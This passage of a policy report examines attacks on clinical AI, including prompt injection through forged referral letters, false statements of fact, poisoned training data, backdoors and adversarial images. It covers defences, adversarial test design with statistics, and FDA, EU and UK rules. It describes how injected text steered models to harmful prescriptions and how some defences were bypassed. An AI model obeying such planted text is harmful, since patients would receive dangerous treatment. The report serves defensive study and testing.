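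For the woman with weak kidneys, the rule might block the drug whenever her kidney function is below a certain value. If the software takes her kidney function from the model's summary, a letter falsely claiming that her kidneys have recovered defeats both the model and the rule. Reading the latest result directly from the laboratory system is safer, because an attacker would have to falsify that result too.

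The rules cannot detect a bad choice among permitted drugs. If a hidden instruction made the software prescribe nifedipine, the prescription would pass every check for most patients, because nifedipine at a normal dose is a reasonable treatment for high blood pressure. Someone also has to keep the rules up to date, and strict limits will block some correct but unusual prescriptions. Doctors who have to override the software several times a day may start doing so without reading the warning. Broader checks, like the knowledge-graph filter for medical statements, cover more errors but produce more false alarms.

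Developers can also set limits on an imaging model's output if they design it to return measurements. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* gives the example of Dynasmile, a dental program that converts a video of a smile into 13 points on the face and 8 measurements. Software can reject a point that is anatomically impossible. It would still accept a wrong measurement within the normal range, so this approach would not help much with a model that only reports "no nodule".

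### Comparing several models

If a hospital runs two or more models on the same case, disagreement between them can signal a problem. The same article proposes a system called MEDLEY that compares models from different vendors and compares a model with its earlier versions. If one vendor's model suddenly differs from all the others, its training data may be corrupt. If every current model differs from the older versions in the same way, a change in medical practice is the more likely cause.

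MEDLEY would first record how often the models normally disagree, then investigate only changes in that pattern, such as a sudden rise in disagreement for one group of patients. This could expose a backdoor that affects a particular group, provided the corruption reached only some of the models.

The alarms would otherwise be unmanageable. Suppose two models each misread 10% of scans, independently of each other. They would disagree on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, of scans, so a radiologist would have to settle 1,800 cases in every 10,000. Both models would be wrong on another 1%, or 100 scans, without raising an alarm.

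The models' errors are unlikely to be independent, especially under attack. The article argues that models with different designs and training data are unlikely to have identical weaknesses. That is plausible when an attacker has corrupted one vendor's data, but less so for altered images, because attacks designed against one model often work on others. Several language models that read the same false letter may also recommend the same wrong treatment. The article describes MEDLEY as unvalidated and leaves open how much computing it would need and how many false alarms it would raise.

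### Monitoring after deployment

A hospital can begin monitoring before anyone relies on the model. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends that higher-risk systems first run silently, so that staff can compare the outputs with clinicians' decisions without affecting patients' care. After launch, the hospital can track how often the model flags a scan, how often clinicians reject its advice and what happens to the patients.

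This works best for problems that affect many people. In the screening example, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% doubles the missed cancers from 6 to 12. Chance alone would usually change the count by only two or three, so the increase would be noticeable once the missed cancers had been found.

Monitoring the total number of errors would not reveal a few targeted attacks. In the example with 100,000 recommendations a year, the model makes about 1,000 ordinary errors. That number would vary by about 32 from year to year by chance, so nobody could see the effect of 10 manipulated letters. Keeping the exact input for every case would make manipulated letters easier to find, but it would create another store of confidential records that the hospital has to protect.

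### Designing a test

To find out whether its defences work, a hospital has to attack them. Before testing a treatment model that reads referral letters, it should specify the threat model, for example an outsider who can add one paragraph to a letter, knows which treatment model the hospital uses and has no password. The threat model should also include the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

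Next, doctors and pharmacists choose specific harms to look for, such as the model recommending a drug the patient's kidneys cannot tolerate, leaving out a known allergy or omitting a cancer from a summary. "Changed answer" is too vague a measure, because language models often word the same advice differently and some changes are harmless. The team should write down the harms before it sees any results, so that it cannot count a harmless change as a success or explain away a harmful one.

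The team should run each attacked case twice more as a control, once with a harmless paragraph of similar length in place of the attack and once with the original letter. If the dangerous drug appears in 20% of attacked cases and 10% of controls, the attack accounts for only half of the failures, and the model also has a safety problem unrelated to the attack. The team needs about 200 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. It can also use the controls to measure a defence's side effects, such as how often a filter blocks a genuine letter.

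Almost any defence will look good if testers use only attacks designed for an undefended model, so they need to know how the defence works and have time to find ways around it. If a filter looks for commands, they should try a false statement of fact. If a detector guards an imaging model, they should attack the detector and the classifier together. If a model uses randomised smoothing, they should calculate an attack that works on average across many noisy copies of the input.

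A test of the model alone also leaves out everything that happens before and after it. The team can set up a copy of the hospital's software with invented patients, send the letters in by the normal route and ask clinicians to handle the cases. The clinicians should agree to take part in a test of errors, without knowing which cases contain them. Suppose the team sends 200 attacked letters:

| Stage | Cases that remain harmful |
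|---|---|
| Attacked letters sent | 200 |
| Model drafts the harmful advice | 120 |
| Draft passes the drug and dose rules | 70 |
| Clinician signs the order | 30 |

In this invented example, the attack succeeds in 60% of cases when the team measures only the model's output and in 15% when it measures signed orders. Testing each stage separately and multiplying the results could be misleading because the rules remove the most obvious errors. The drafts that reach the clinician are therefore more plausible, and she will probably catch a smaller share of them than in a test with errors of every kind.

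The hospital has to repeat the test after each update to the model, its instructions, the guidelines it retrieves or the rules that check its output. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* notes that vendors of commercial models may not disclose exactly which version is running, and recommends keeping transcripts or a fixed set of representative outputs. The hospital can then rerun the same cases to look for changes the vendor never announced. The team also needs new attacks each time, because developers may have defended only against those in the old test.

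### What small samples can show

The thalidomide attack on GPT-5 worked in five runs out of five, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%. That lower limit is the rate *p* at which five successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

*p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.48

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 48% to 100%.

The 3/*n* rule of thumb for a record without incidents comes from a similar calculation. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

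| Runs without a harmful output | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a hospital tests an attack 100 times and gets no harmful recommendations, it can rule out harm rates above about 3%. If all 100,000 of its yearly recommendations faced the same attack, up to 3,000 could still be harmful.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If a team writes 10 letters and runs each one 10 times, but the model always responds to a given letter in the same way, the 100 results provide only as much information as 10 runs, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 3%. Testing new patients and new wording adds more information than repeating the same case.

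The 48% and 3% figures apply only to further cases from the same source, with the same model and the same kind of manipulation. A real attacker looks for something the testers did not try, and neither figure covers that. For example, in one of the systems that Sakib and colleagues studied, defences that stopped injected instructions still let through many false claims of an expert consensus. A hospital that had tested only injected instructions could have recorded 100 clean runs and concluded that the failure rate was below 3%.

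The lower bound of 48% fails in the same way. After an update, the thalidomide attack might never work while a slightly different one works every time. More runs would narrow both intervals, but the intervals would still not apply to other attacks. Randomised smoothing covers untested changes, but only those shorter than *R*, and it does not protect against a false sentence in a letter.

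## What regulators require

A hospital can decide how hard to attack its own software when testing it, but a manufacturer may have to satisfy a regulator before selling any. In the United States, the FDA has authority only over software functions that meet the legal definition of a medical device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

### Two tools and four criteria

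In 2016 Congress removed some clinical decision support from that definition through the 21st Century Cures Act. The agency's current reading of the exemption is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or sensors, or patterns such as repeated heart rate readings.
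2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, a single test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The 66-year-old woman's doctors used two programs, and the criteria separate them:

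| Criterion | Program that marks the lung nodule | Program that ranks her treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Fails | Passes if it uses written reports and single test results |
| 2. Medical information | No longer matters | Passes |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | No longer matters | Passes, because a ranked list leaves the choice to the oncologist |
| 4. Basis open to review | No longer matters | Depends on what the program shows her |

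The imaging program is a device regardless of what else it does. Whether the ranking program is a device depends on the last criterion, which FDA illustrates with two nearly identical products. One ranks chemotherapy drugs using the results of earlier clinical studies. It gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and lists each drug's warnings, so it is exempt. The other ranks treatments for depression in the same way but leaves out the full reports and does not identify the matching studies, so it is a device.

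LLMs are harder to classify, and none of the agency's examples settles the question. The agency recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the validation results. It also wants the doctor to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, and whether any input was missing, corrupted or unexpected. A program that retrieves guidelines can display the passages it found, but a rationale written by an LLM does not prove that the doctor is seeing the real basis for the recommendation.

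The criteria also don't cover deliberate manipulation. Suppose the letter from another clinic contains a false claim that the woman's kidneys have recovered. The program could correctly cite the letter, and the oncologist would find a plausible basis for the recommendation. She would catch the error only if the program also showed her the latest laboratory result. If the letter contains hidden instructions, she would not see them by opening it.

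The agency does not intend to regulate software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a diagnosis for the doctor to check. If the same software also analyses the image, it is a device. A vision-language model that drafts reports from scans therefore needs authorisation. An LLM that works only from the radiologist's report may not need it, even though the scan influences its output indirectly and it can repeat the radiologist's mistakes.

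Some software that works only with health records is still a device. One of the agency's examples is a program that detects sepsis from medical information and alerts staff, which seems to describe the Epic sepsis model. The AI Clinician would also count as a device, because it analyses repeated measurements and picks a specific dose for a patient in urgent danger. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is a device too, although Doctronic regards its prescription renewals in Utah as medical practice.

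### A single recommendation

Until this year, software had to offer more than one option to escape regulation. The FDA still considers a single, specific treatment instruction to fail the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the rules for devices if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls this change a significant departure. The agency could withdraw this "enforcement discretion" without a new law.

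The examples include a program that recommends one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another sends patients with chronic back pain either to a surgeon or to treatment without surgery. The agency would regulate a version for back pain after an accident, which might need immediate treatment.

The National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. In practice the manufacturer has to judge first, and specialists often disagree. The tumour board at Manipal and the doctors in Copenhagen would have given different answers about some cancers. A list also has a safety advantage over a single answer, because if manipulated text moves the wrong drug to the top, the doctor can still see the right one below it.

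### Urgent decisions and automation bias

Lawyers disagree about how the guidance treats urgent decisions. According to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, the FDA removed urgency and automation bias as factors under the third criterion, which widens the range of exempt software. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* states that software for time-critical decisions remains a device.

The text supports AGG's reading. The 6 January edition moved most of the discussion from the third criterion to the fourth but left a stray sentence behind, as the National Law Review noticed. The 29 January edition corrected this. Under the fourth criterion, the agency still does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the advice. Software has to meet all four criteria to be exempt, so moving the rule does not create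 an exemption.

The leniency towards single recommendations does not help either, because it covers only software that meets the other criteria. In the agency's examples, a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can qualify, but one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours cannot.

The agency also considers how automated the software is. It defines automation bias to include following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt, and it argues that time pressure increases the bias. Cooley objects that the agency cites only a 2004 paper from an aeronautics institute as evidence, written before smartphones were common, and that doctors make urgent decisions all the time.

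The cited evidence is limited, but newer experiments support the concern. Physicians in Yesil's simulated intensive care cases made harmful decisions in about half of the cases the hostile AI targeted. A delay could not have hurt a real patient in these simulations, so the problem may not be limited to urgent decisions. If it also affects less urgent ones, the FDA's rule is too narrow rather than too strict, because doctors may not check advice even when they have time.

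### What device makers have to show

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. This helps explain why so few have been tested in trials with patients. The maker of an imaging model typically submits its accuracy on a set of test scans, which is evidence of how it performs on ordinary cases.

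Security rules come from section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in 2023. It covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) reads this broadly. A device that has a USB port counts as able to connect, even if its maker never meant anyone to connect it. A manufacturer of a cyber device must:

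- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the product is on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them
- supply regular updates for known vulnerabilities, and fix critical ones as soon as possible
- have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- provide a list of the software components in the product

These duties would have helped in some of the earlier cases. The process for outside reports is meant to prevent failures like the one Mindgard described, in which a company's support team twice closed a warning about a chatbot. A hospital could use the component list to check whether a product contains a code library with a known flaw. The list would be less useful against data poisoning, because it may not show what the model learned from 250 bad documents.

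The current guidance on these duties dates from 3 February 2026. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes it as a reissue that updates references to the FDA's new quality rules. The guidance recommends several kinds of test. In penetration testing, people try to break into the product, and the manufacturer reports who the testers were, how independent they were of the developers, how long they had, which methods they used and what they found. In fuzz testing, a program feeds the software malformed or unexpected input to see whether it crashes or misbehaves.

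Penetration testing and fuzz testing are not the same as searching for adversarial examples. A penetration tester might discover that scans travel over the network without encryption, as Mirsky's team did, and fuzz testing might reveal that a damaged DICOM file crashes the viewer. But an adversarial mammogram is a valid file with a small, calculated change that random changes would almost never produce. The guidance's list of tests does not mention adversarial images, prompt injection or poisoned training data, but the list is not exhaustive. A manufacturer could test for them anyway, and "abuse or misuse cases" might be read to cover them.

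Even so, two parts of the guidance suit AI models well. The FDA says manufacturers should describe how their systems would withstand an attack that harms many patients at once. Its example is a ward where every bedside monitor restarts at the same moment, but a corrupted model update sent to hundreds of hospitals would also qualify. The agency also distinguishes security flaws from ordinary bugs. A manufacturer may reasonably leave a bug unfixed if it rarely causes trouble, but a security flaw that rarely appears by chance, such as an adversarial example, may need fixing because an attacker can trigger it on purpose.

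The FDA's guidance is not binding, and the word "should" in it indicates a recommendation. The law requires reasonable assurance of security but does not prescribe an adversarial test.

### The draft for AI devices and planned updates

In January 2025, the FDA published a draft guidance specifically for AI-enabled device software. It addresses the attacks in this report more directly, listing data poisoning and model evasion (another term for adversarial examples) among the threats that manufacturers should consider. But it is still a draft, and the FDA marked it as not for implementation when it invited comments. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the guidance is one of the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026.

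Manufacturers can get some updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on their use for AI in December 2024. A plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

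Suppose a company plans to retrain its nodule detector on images from new scanners. The plan might require at least 90% sensitivity on a fixed set of test scans before each release. This would protect patients from an update that performs worse on ordinary scans, but a backdoored model would still pass. To cover poisoning, the company would also have to check where the new training scans came from and who labelled them.

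After release, manufacturers do most of the checking. The FDA recommends that manufacturers repeat their security tests at intervals that depend on the risk, for example once a year. The agency relies largely on inspections and on reports of malfunctions and injuries, which rarely capture a wrong output. It does not check exempt software.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking the public how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency had published several documents on AI devices without setting out a comprehensive vision. The discussion paper does not formally set one out either. It proposes no policy change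 and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The paper sorts software by two things: how independently it acts, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives these examples:

| | Lower consequences | Higher consequences |
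|---|---|---|
| Gives information | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts by itself | Prescribes an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The more independent the software and the more serious the consequences, the more evidence its maker would need. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make the instruction count as information only. Software for patients may rank as higher risk than the same software for doctors, because patients are less able to check it. Sending every user to the emergency department would also count against a product.

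This scheme is a better guide to risk than whether a product contains an LLM, but neither scale measures how easily an outsider can reach the model. Two programs might draft the same treatment plan, one from fields that hospital staff fill in and the other from letters and web pages. They act equally independently and their errors are equally serious, but a sentence in a forged letter could change only the second program's plan.

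The paper's proposed tests address part of this problem. They follow what *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) calls a "competency-based approach", which resembles the way medicine examines doctors. A product would first go through up to ten kinds of automated tests, chosen to suit its use. These include tests of whether it recognises emergencies, expresses uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and performs equally well for different groups of patients.

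One of the ten tests is directly about manipulation. Innolitics says it tests whether the product stays within its permitted role under adversarial prompts, prompt injection, emotional pressure and long conversations that drift off course. Refusing too much would also count as a failure, which addresses the problem of models that become safer but useless. Another test, for robustness, covers accidental variation from repeated runs, rewording and reordered input. In Innolitics' account, none of the ten tests covers altered images or poisoned training data.

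Testers would examine the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, rather than the underlying model alone, because a product's instructions, retrieved documents and output checks can all change the result of an attack. The dispute in Utah over whether Mindgard had tested the right chatbot was about this difference.

After the automated tests, the manufacturer would confirm the results in one of five ways: running the product on old patient records, using it silently alongside normal care, testing it in consultations with actors, having doctors review real cases, or conducting a prospective study. Not every product would need a prospective study. For questions without a single right answer, the paper suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or with a typical clinician.

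### More monitoring in exchange for less testing

The most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if its manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) links this idea to the way generative models' outputs can vary and change over time. The manufacturer might regularly repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for gradual changes.

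Innolitics strongly supports requiring less study before launch in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. It also argues that monitoring would catch failures nobody had predicted. The firm sells services to such companies, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its argument about changing models is sound. A product may run on another company's LLM, and that company can update the model without asking the device maker. The FDA has asked how manufacturers should handle such changes.

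Monitoring can replace some evidence about average performance, but it is a poor substitute for adversarial testing before release. In the earlier example with 100,000 recommendations a year, 10 of them manipulated, clinicians who reviewed 1% of the outputs would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing even one manipulated case, and they might not recognise it. Before release, testers can look for such attacks deliberately.

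The paper also suggests a confidential file in which the developer of a general-purpose model could describe its training data, known failures in health care and update policy. Device makers could refer to the file in their own applications. Knowing where the training data came from would help a reviewer judge the risk of poisoning. But the file would be voluntary, and the paper acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose this information.

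Comments are open until 19 October 2026, so the published reactions come mostly from law firms and consultants. FDA officials hope that the result will serve as a model for other countries. The agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 also include a draft guidance on generative AI, which Taylor reports is the only new draft on the top list. The list covers what the agency intends to publish, and one of the seven other documents on it was left over from the year before.

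It is unclear whether any generative product has gone through the existing rules. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, which agrees with Mesko's count. Innolitics, however, points to UpDoc, a product with an LLM function that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The accounts may differ because of what the LLM does in UpDoc. Innolitics says the product uses an LLM to converse with the user but follows a fixed protocol underneath. If that is right, the FDA has accepted a design in which a manipulated conversation has limited influence on the treatment, and has not yet had to judge an LLM that chooses the treatment itself.

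### The European Union

The drug-ranking program that might be exempt in the United States is a medical device in the EU. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating individual patients, with no exception for software that explains its reasoning. Software that informs such decisions belongs to at least class IIa, the second-lowest risk class. It belongs to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or lead to surgery, and to class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A program that recommends cancer drugs could easily fall into class IIb or III.

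A notified body must assess any product in class IIa or above before it goes on sale. Notified bodies are independent organisations, many of them private companies, that governments authorise to do this work. The regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks, produce clinical evidence and protect their software against unauthorised access. It predates the current generation of AI and does not mention adversarial examples.

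The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" AI. A medical AI system is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it, so both of the woman's programs would qualify. The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a separate approval.

Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It treats accidents and attacks separately. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and it must resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. For attacks on AI in particular, the manufacturer must take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to:

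- data poisoning, which manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, which manipulates ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model

This is much more specific than anything in section 524B. The article does not name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a letter is an input designed to make the model err. Backdoors in a downloaded model would count as model poisoning.

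Article 15 still does not prescribe a test. It sets no perturbation budget or maximum attack success rate, and the phrase "where appropriate" leaves room to argue that an attack is too unlikely to matter. Article 9 of the Act requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they have set in advance. A company could hardly show that its protection against adversarial examples works without trying some. The number and strength of the examples it must try depend largely on technical standards, which the European standards bodies are behind schedule in writing.

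The EU's AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing for one kind of AI, the most powerful general-purpose models, which it considers a "systemic risk". Their developers must carry out the tests and document them. Some medical products run on these models. But the tests are for large-scale dangers in the general model, so they would not show whether a hospital's treatment program follows instructions in a referral letter.

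The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. They were due to apply from August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them for AI in regulated products. High-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, have an earlier date of 2 December 2027. A product already on sale when the requirements begin will have to meet them only if its manufacturer later changes the design significantly.

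Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's only explicit requirement to defend medical AI against poisoning and adversarial examples, may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different list in the Act. If that becomes law, Article 15 would affect devices only through later rules under the Medical Device Regulation. Manufacturers would avoid overlapping requirements, but their duty to defend against these attacks would depend on what the later rules contained.

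European checks after release are more regular than American ones. A notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year, with occasional unannounced visits. Manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, and sooner after a death. Under the AI Act, hospitals will also have to monitor high-risk systems and keep the logs these systems generate for at least six months. The logs would help an investigator who suspects a manipulated recommendation, provided they contain the input. The six-month minimum is too short for cases such as a missed cancer that comes to light two years later.

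### Models that hospitals build themselves

Rules written for companies that sell products don't suit an academic hospital that develops a model for its own patients. The hospital may have the best data for the task but no budget for a formal application. One answer is a separate set of rules for such hospitals, which the EU already has. The Medical Device Regulation lets a hospital make and use its own device without review by a notified body if no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. The hospital must still satisfy the basic safety requirements, document its work and review its experience with the device. It may not transfer the device to another institution or make it on an industrial scale.

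Keeping a model in one hospital also limits the harm a poisoning attack could do. A hospital that trains on its own scans can find out who labelled them, which it could not do with a vendor's data. The risk is that the same team builds the model, tests it and decides whether it is good enough. Because no notified body assesses a device built in-house, it would also appear to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category, and so outside Article 15.

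Separate rules make sense if they replace the outside assessment with another independent check, such as a test by a second hospital. This check matters because models can look best at the hospitals that supplied their training data, as Zech's pneumonia models did. The second hospital could test for manipulation at the same time, at little extra cost.

### The United Kingdom

Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 in Great Britain. These put much diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers themselves declare that their products comply. The MHRA has long planned to move such software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, and Great Britain also accepts many devices approved under them.

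The UK medical device regulations contain no equivalent of Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The MHRA treats AI software as a medical device if it has a medical purpose, and expects its maker to manage the risks, including security risks. Stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025, giving makers more detailed duties to collect data and report incidents.

The MHRA has so far preferred to test ways of regulating before setting new requirements. In its AI Airlock, which began in 2024, companies and officials work together on particular products' problems, such as how to monitor a model after release. In September 2025 the agency also set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. This approach lets the regulator adapt quickly to new attacks, but until it sets specific requirements, a manufacturer that never tests for such attacks breaks no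 specific rule.

### Should adversarial testing be mandatory?

The best argument for requiring adversarial testing is that no other evidence, not even a large trial like MASAI, shows how a model behaves under attack. Hospitals also can't easily compare products on robustness, so a company that spends money on it gains little advantage over one that doesn't. And a manufacturer can run a test once for every hospital, while hospitals can test only the parts of a system they can access, which usually don't include the model's weights.

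The work involved in testing depends mostly on how many outputs a person has to judge. Suppose a manufacturer tests a treatment program against five kinds of attack. For each, it runs 200 attacked cases and two sets of 200 controls, which makes 3,000 outputs. If a clinician needs two minutes for each output, the test takes 100 hours. Most companies can manage that, and it is far less work than having 300 hospitals spend 100 hours each. But if the underlying model changes every month and the test is repeated each time, the total rises to 1,200 hours a year, which might be too much for a small company or an academic hospital.

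Another language model could do some of the judging. The FDA's discussion paper would allow this if the judge is independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer, and Innolitics suggests having experts label 1,000 reports so that a model can judge the other 9,000. But an LLM judge can return unusable ratings, as in Lee, Jang and Choi's study, and the attack being tested might also work on the judge.

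Critics could also object that any official test would soon be out of date. Once the attacks are public, developers can train their models to resist only those attacks. The FDA's paper notes a related problem with public medical benchmarks. A regulator could keep its attacks secret and replace them regularly, but it would need staff who can invent new ones as fast as attackers do.

A more serious objection is that a pass could give false reassurance. It would cover only the attacks in the test, but a hospital might take the certificate as proof that the product is secure and become less careful about its own network and documents.

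A pass mark for resistance to attacks could even make care worse. SafeMed-R1 became more resistant to attacks but lost some accuracy on ordinary images. If a regulator demanded that level of resistance from every imaging model, patients would face more ordinary errors, while nobody has yet documented a patient harmed by an adversarial image. For a product that outsiders can hardly reach, the added errors would outweigh the protection.

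These objections apply mostly to fixed tests and pass marks, and much less to a duty to test and report the results. The manufacturer would state who might attack its product and how, have independent testers try, and publish the number of attempts, the number of harmful outputs and how much any defence reduced ordinary accuracy. The FDA already recommends almost the same report for penetration tests. Publishing summary figures without working attacks would limit the help to attackers. The duty could also depend on exposure, with more frequent tests for a program that reads letters from outside than for one that receives signed scans over an encrypted connection.

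In the United States, a duty to run adversarial tests that applied only to devices might miss the program that ranks the woman's treatments, even though anyone who can send her oncologist a letter can try to manipulate it. The program that marks her nodule would need a test, although an attacker would have to reach the hospital's scans to exploit it. Congress could close this gap by changing the exemption. Until then, a hospital that wants an exempt program tested would have to require the test in the purchase contract or run it itself.
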